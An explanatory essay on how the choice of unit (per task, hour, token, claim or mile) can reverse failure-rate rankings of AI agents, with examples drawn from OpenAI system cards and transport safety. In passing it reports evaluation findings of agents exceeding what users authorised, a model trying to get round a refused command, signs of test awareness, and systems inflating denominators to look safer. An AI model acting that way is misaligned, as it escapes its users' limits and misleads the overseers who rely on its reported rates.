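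In the following example, two agents do identical tasks and each failed task counts as one failure:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Time per task | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Tokens per task | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Failures per hour of work | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Failures per 10 million tokens | 1 | 2.5 |

B fails half as often as A per task, but twice as often per hour and 2.5 times as often per token. The ranking changes because A takes four times as long on each task and uses five times as many tokens.

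Which agent meets a fixed limit also depends on the unit. Only B meets a limit of 1.5 failures in 1,000 tasks, and only A meets a limit of 0.05 failures an hour. The hourly limit is stricter for B, the faster agent, allowing it 0.83 failures in 1,000 tasks compared with 3.3 for A. The two limits are equivalent only for an agent that does about 33 tasks an hour.

Before worrying about a reversal, the company should check that the agents really differ. It would need to run each agent on about 23,500 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 2 and 1 per 1,000 tasks at the usual 5% significance level. It also needs good averages for time and tokens, since an agent may use very different amounts on two runs of the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* includes a score for this variation, based on cost, time and the number of calls to outside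 software.

A similar reversal appears in published results. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, reports scores on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well agents use a computer. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. If we treat the scores as pass rates, Astra failed 27% of tasks and Sol failed 34%. But Astra had 0.41 failures per hour and Sol had only 0.27, because Sol attempted fewer tasks per hour. Sol's lower hourly rate would give someone who wants a form filled in no reason to prefer it.

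### Wrong claims and wrong responses

The reversal in OpenAI's 2025 data on ChatGPT traffic, where o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o by claim but slightly worse by response, is much narrower. OpenAI's chart also covers the two main GPT-5 models. If the claim percentages pool all of a model's claims together, we can work out how many claims, right and wrong, each model made:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Claims per response (calculated) | Wrong claims per response (calculated) |
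|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 8.8 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 7.8 | 1.01 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.5 | 0.34 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 6.5 | 0.63 |

GPT-4o's error rate per claim was 1.6% higher than o3's, but o3 made about 13% more claims per response, so it made more errors per response.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) counts both minor and major errors in the claim rate, but only major errors in the response rate. Still, o3's extra claims are enough to explain why it did worse per response, even if its errors were no more likely to be major. For both models, dividing the share of responses with a major error by the number of wrong claims per response gives about 0.2.

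The difference per claim is also too small to mean much. OpenAI would have needed roughly 210,000 independent claims from each model, or about 26,000 responses, for a gap of 0.2 percentage points to reach the usual level of statistical significance. An AI model graded the claims, and people who checked its judgements agreed with 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Even so, a slight difference in how it graded the two models' writing could produce a gap of 0.2 points. The safest reading is that o3 and GPT-4o were about equally accurate per claim and that o3 made more claims.

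In later models, an increase in claims per response has sometimes hidden most of an improvement in accuracy per claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card reports that, on conversations in which users had flagged errors, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. If the 23% means that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%, GPT-5.5 would have done worse per response than GPT-5.4 with about 30% more claims.

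For GPT-5, the change in the number of claims had the opposite effect. gpt-5-thinking's error rate was 65% lower than o3's per claim but 78% lower per response, partly because the model made fewer claims. A reader who saw only the per-response rates would overestimate the improvement in GPT-5's accuracy and miss most of the improvement in GPT-5.5's.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August update to ChatGPT, still reports both measures, on three sets of difficult prompts. It summarises GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates as roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The announcement, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, uses only the response measure and reports a 68% reduction on financial, medical and legal prompts.

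In September, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra changed the second measure from the claim rate to whether the model repeats the specific error a user flagged. That is useful, but it doesn't show how much of an improvement comes from shorter answers. This matters for GPT-6 Sol, which the same card covers, because its answers on a health test were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If its answers to the flagged prompts shrank as much, and the number of claims fell in proportion, the response error rate could fall by up to 45% with no change in accuracy per claim.

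### Denominators the system controls

When a chatbot writes more, its errors are divided by more tokens and more claims. Adding ten true but unnecessary statements to a response with one error lowers the error rate per claim, but the customer still gets the same error. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, has a related problem. Longer answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. Answers of 2,000 characters keep their score. On the version for clinicians, each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

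The adjustment can change the ranking. On the clinicians' version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.1 with answers averaging 3,228 characters, and GPT-6 Sol scored 59.5 with answers less than half as long. After the adjustment, GPT-6 Sol was ahead by 60.8 to 60.5. But the adjustment is reliable only within the range of answer lengths OpenAI used to calculate it, and GPT-6 Sol's answers on some other versions of the test were shorter than any in that range.

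Hidden reasoning has a larger effect on token counts. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the user may never see it. Suppose 15,000 of agent A's 20,000 tokens are hidden reasoning and agent B doesn't reason at all. If every token counts, A has 1 failure per 10 million tokens and B has 2.5. If only the tokens that a user sees count, A has 4 and B still has 2.5. The same model can also use very different numbers of tokens, since some ChatGPT subscribers can now choose how much effort GPT-5.6 Sol puts into a response.

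Agents can also change the number of tasks. If agent A's log records each job as five subtasks, and one failed subtask ruins a job, A's failure rate falls from 2 in 1,000 jobs to 0.4 in 1,000 subtasks. A then appears to beat B, which has 1 failure in 1,000. This can happen without intent to mislead. OpenAI's *dots*, a line of always-on agents launched in September 2026, often delegate work to other agents, so a count of agent runs would rise with the amount of delegation.

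Grouping tasks has the opposite effect. In one of OpenAI's tests, a dot worked through a series of tasks in the same environment, and graders flagged the series if the dot went moderately beyond what the user had authorised. They flagged 8.6% of series with seven tasks and 19.7% of series with twelve. A developer that tested on short series would report a lower rate than one that tested the same agent on long ones. If each task had carried the same independent risk, graders would have flagged only about 14% of the longer series, so the risk per task seems to have grown as well.

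An agent's failure rate per hour depends on how fast it works and how long it waits. An always-on agent may spend most of the day waiting for an email, and counting that time as exposure lowers its failure rate. Agent A could halve its rate per clock hour by pausing for four minutes after every task. Counting only working hours removes the benefit of pausing but still favors a slow agent over a fast one.

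A system can inflate all these denominators itself, so they fail the earlier test. The number of original customer requests is harder to inflate, because someone outside the system decides when there is a new one.

### Planes, trains and driverless miles

Transport safety has a well-known version of the same problem. A widely reproduced set of British figures for 1990 to 2000 gives passenger deaths by distance, time and journey:

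| Mode | Deaths per billion kilometres | Deaths per billion hours | Deaths per billion journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 0.05 | 30.8 | 117 |
| Rail | 0.6 | 30 | 20 |
| Car | 3.1 | 130 | 40 |

Flying was by far the safest of the three per kilometre, about level with rail per hour, and the most dangerous per journey. The reversal condition explains why air and car switch order. The death rate per kilometre was 62 times as high by car as by air, but the figures imply that the average flight was about 180 times as long as the average drive (2,340 kilometres against 13).

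Deaths per kilometre are most useful to someone deciding whether to fly or drive between two distant cities, because the distance is about the same either way. Deaths per journey are misleading for that decision, since they compare a flight abroad with a drive to the shops. The per-journey figure would be more useful to someone deciding whether to make a trip at all.

Driverless-car companies mostly count miles, which lets them compare their cars with human drivers, because US road deaths are also recorded per mile. But some miles are more dangerous than others, so a company could lower its rate by driving on easier roads. Waymo's comparison with human drivers in the same areas partly corrects for this.

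Comparing crashes per mile can still hide a difference that matters to passengers. Suppose a driverless taxi travels 14 miles for every 10 miles with a passenger, because it drives empty between customers. If it crashes as often per mile as a private car, replacing private trips with taxi trips would lead to 40% more crashes for the same amount of passenger travel. Some of the extra crashes would affect people in other cars and on the pavements.

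### Giving every system the same work

The best protection against a misleading denominator is to give every system the same tasks. OpenAI did this when it simulated how GPT-6 Sol would behave as a coding agent for OpenAI staff. On 50,319 matched tasks, GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66. Because both models did the same number of tasks, the 36% reduction doesn't depend on how many tokens or steps each one used. If flags arise independently, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time.

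Comparing two cards can be very misleading when they don't share a workload. The GPT-5.5 card reports a 0.01% rate of similarly graded misbehaviour, about an eighth of GPT-6 Sol's 0.083%. But OpenAI got the 0.01% by grading only the final turn of each resampled conversation, while the 0.083% is a rate per task. OpenAI warns that its graders, data and policies also change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from different cards.

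Comparing models on a shared workload has limits. OpenAI's tasks came from its own employees, and the company cautions that the results don't directly measure safety elsewhere. Test awareness may also affect the results. GPT-6 Sol's reasoning showed signs of it in 4.76% of the matched tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.56%, although excluding tasks where any of the compared models showed such signs barely changed the result. Customers may also give a better agent harder work, so a fixed set of old tasks can show an improvement that customers don't experience.

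### Fixing the unit and reporting a second one

A company should choose its unit before it sees the results, because afterwards it can pick whichever unit favours the system it prefers. The choice of measures in a launch announcement can easily come under suspicion. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its post on GPT-6 Astra, withdrew it, and republished it with different evaluation metrics that seemed to favour the model. OpenAI said it withdrew the post for a reason unrelated to the performance figures.

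A developer that commits to a unit in advance can still choose one that favours its agent. If it knows the agent is slow, for example, it could choose an hourly rate to make failures look rarer, so the customer or regulator should have a say in the choice. Sometimes a tester also has good reason to change a measure. OpenAI updated several of its misbehaviour tests in September 2026. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a refused command in 5% of runs on the old version and 7.3% on the new one. OpenAI kept the old results in the main card and put the new ones in an appendix, with new scores for the older models, so readers can see how much of a change comes from the test.

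Reporting failure rates in a second unit shows whether the ranking changes with the unit. For the two agents, the company could publish the number of failures and the total tasks, working hours and tokens, so that readers could calculate any of the rates themselves. If one agent has the lower failure rate in every unit, the choice of unit doesn't affect the ranking.

When two units give different verdicts, reporting both rates shows the conflict but doesn't settle which verdict to use. If the company required agents to meet both limits, it would have to reject both, because agent A fails the limit per task and agent B fails the limit per hour. The company needs to decide in advance which unit represents the harm it cares about, and treat exceeding the other limit as a warning.

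### Adding up the harm

Another approach is to estimate the total harm from a fixed amount of work. If the company has 10,000 tasks a month, agent A will fail about 20 of them and agent B about 10. A will take 667 hours and B 167, but the hours don't affect the number of failures. B is therefore better for a fixed workload, and its hourly failure rate is higher only because it finishes faster.

The company can then take severity into account. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule during a task by the average severity of the violations, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If all of A's 20 failures were low in severity and all of B's 10 were high, A's weighted total would be 5 and B's would be 10, so A would be the better choice although it fails twice as often.

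This answer depends on the weights, which count one serious violation as four minor ones. That seems far too low a weight for a serious violation if it is a deleted database and the minor ones are badly formatted reports. The paper also weights each task by its worst violation, so a task with five medium violations counts the same as a task with one. A company can try several sets of weights to see whether the ranking changes, but it should still keep a separate limit for catastrophic failures.

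### When speed does increase the risk

One objection to judging agents per task is that the harm people suffer depends on how many failures occur in a given time. If both agents run all day, A completes 360 tasks and has 0.72 failures on average, while B completes 1,440 and has 1.44. The people those failures harm are worse off with B, even though B is more reliable per task.

The objection is right when a faster agent does more work. B causes more failures than A in total once it does more than twice as many tasks, and it could do four times as many. Whether it does depends on where the work comes from. Customers won't have more billing disputes because the support chatbot answers faster, so for that service the rate per task is the better guide. An agent that sends sales emails or looks for its own work isn't limited by customer requests in this way. Lower prices can also increase the number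 of tasks, because a company that pays less per task may find more tasks to automate.

Failures per hour also matter when people have to catch the failures. If both agents run continuously, A fails about every 33 hours and B about every 17. A member of staff who needs a full day to find and repair each failure can keep up with A but will fall steadily behind with B. The company should therefore forecast how many tasks each agent will do, and calculate both the total number of failures and how quickly they will arrive.

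If the hourly rate is the problem, the company can also slow down B, the faster agent. At 50 tasks an hour instead of 60, B would have 0.05 failures an hour, which is exactly the limit. Slowing A down would reduce its hourly rate too, but A would still fail 2 tasks in every 1,000.
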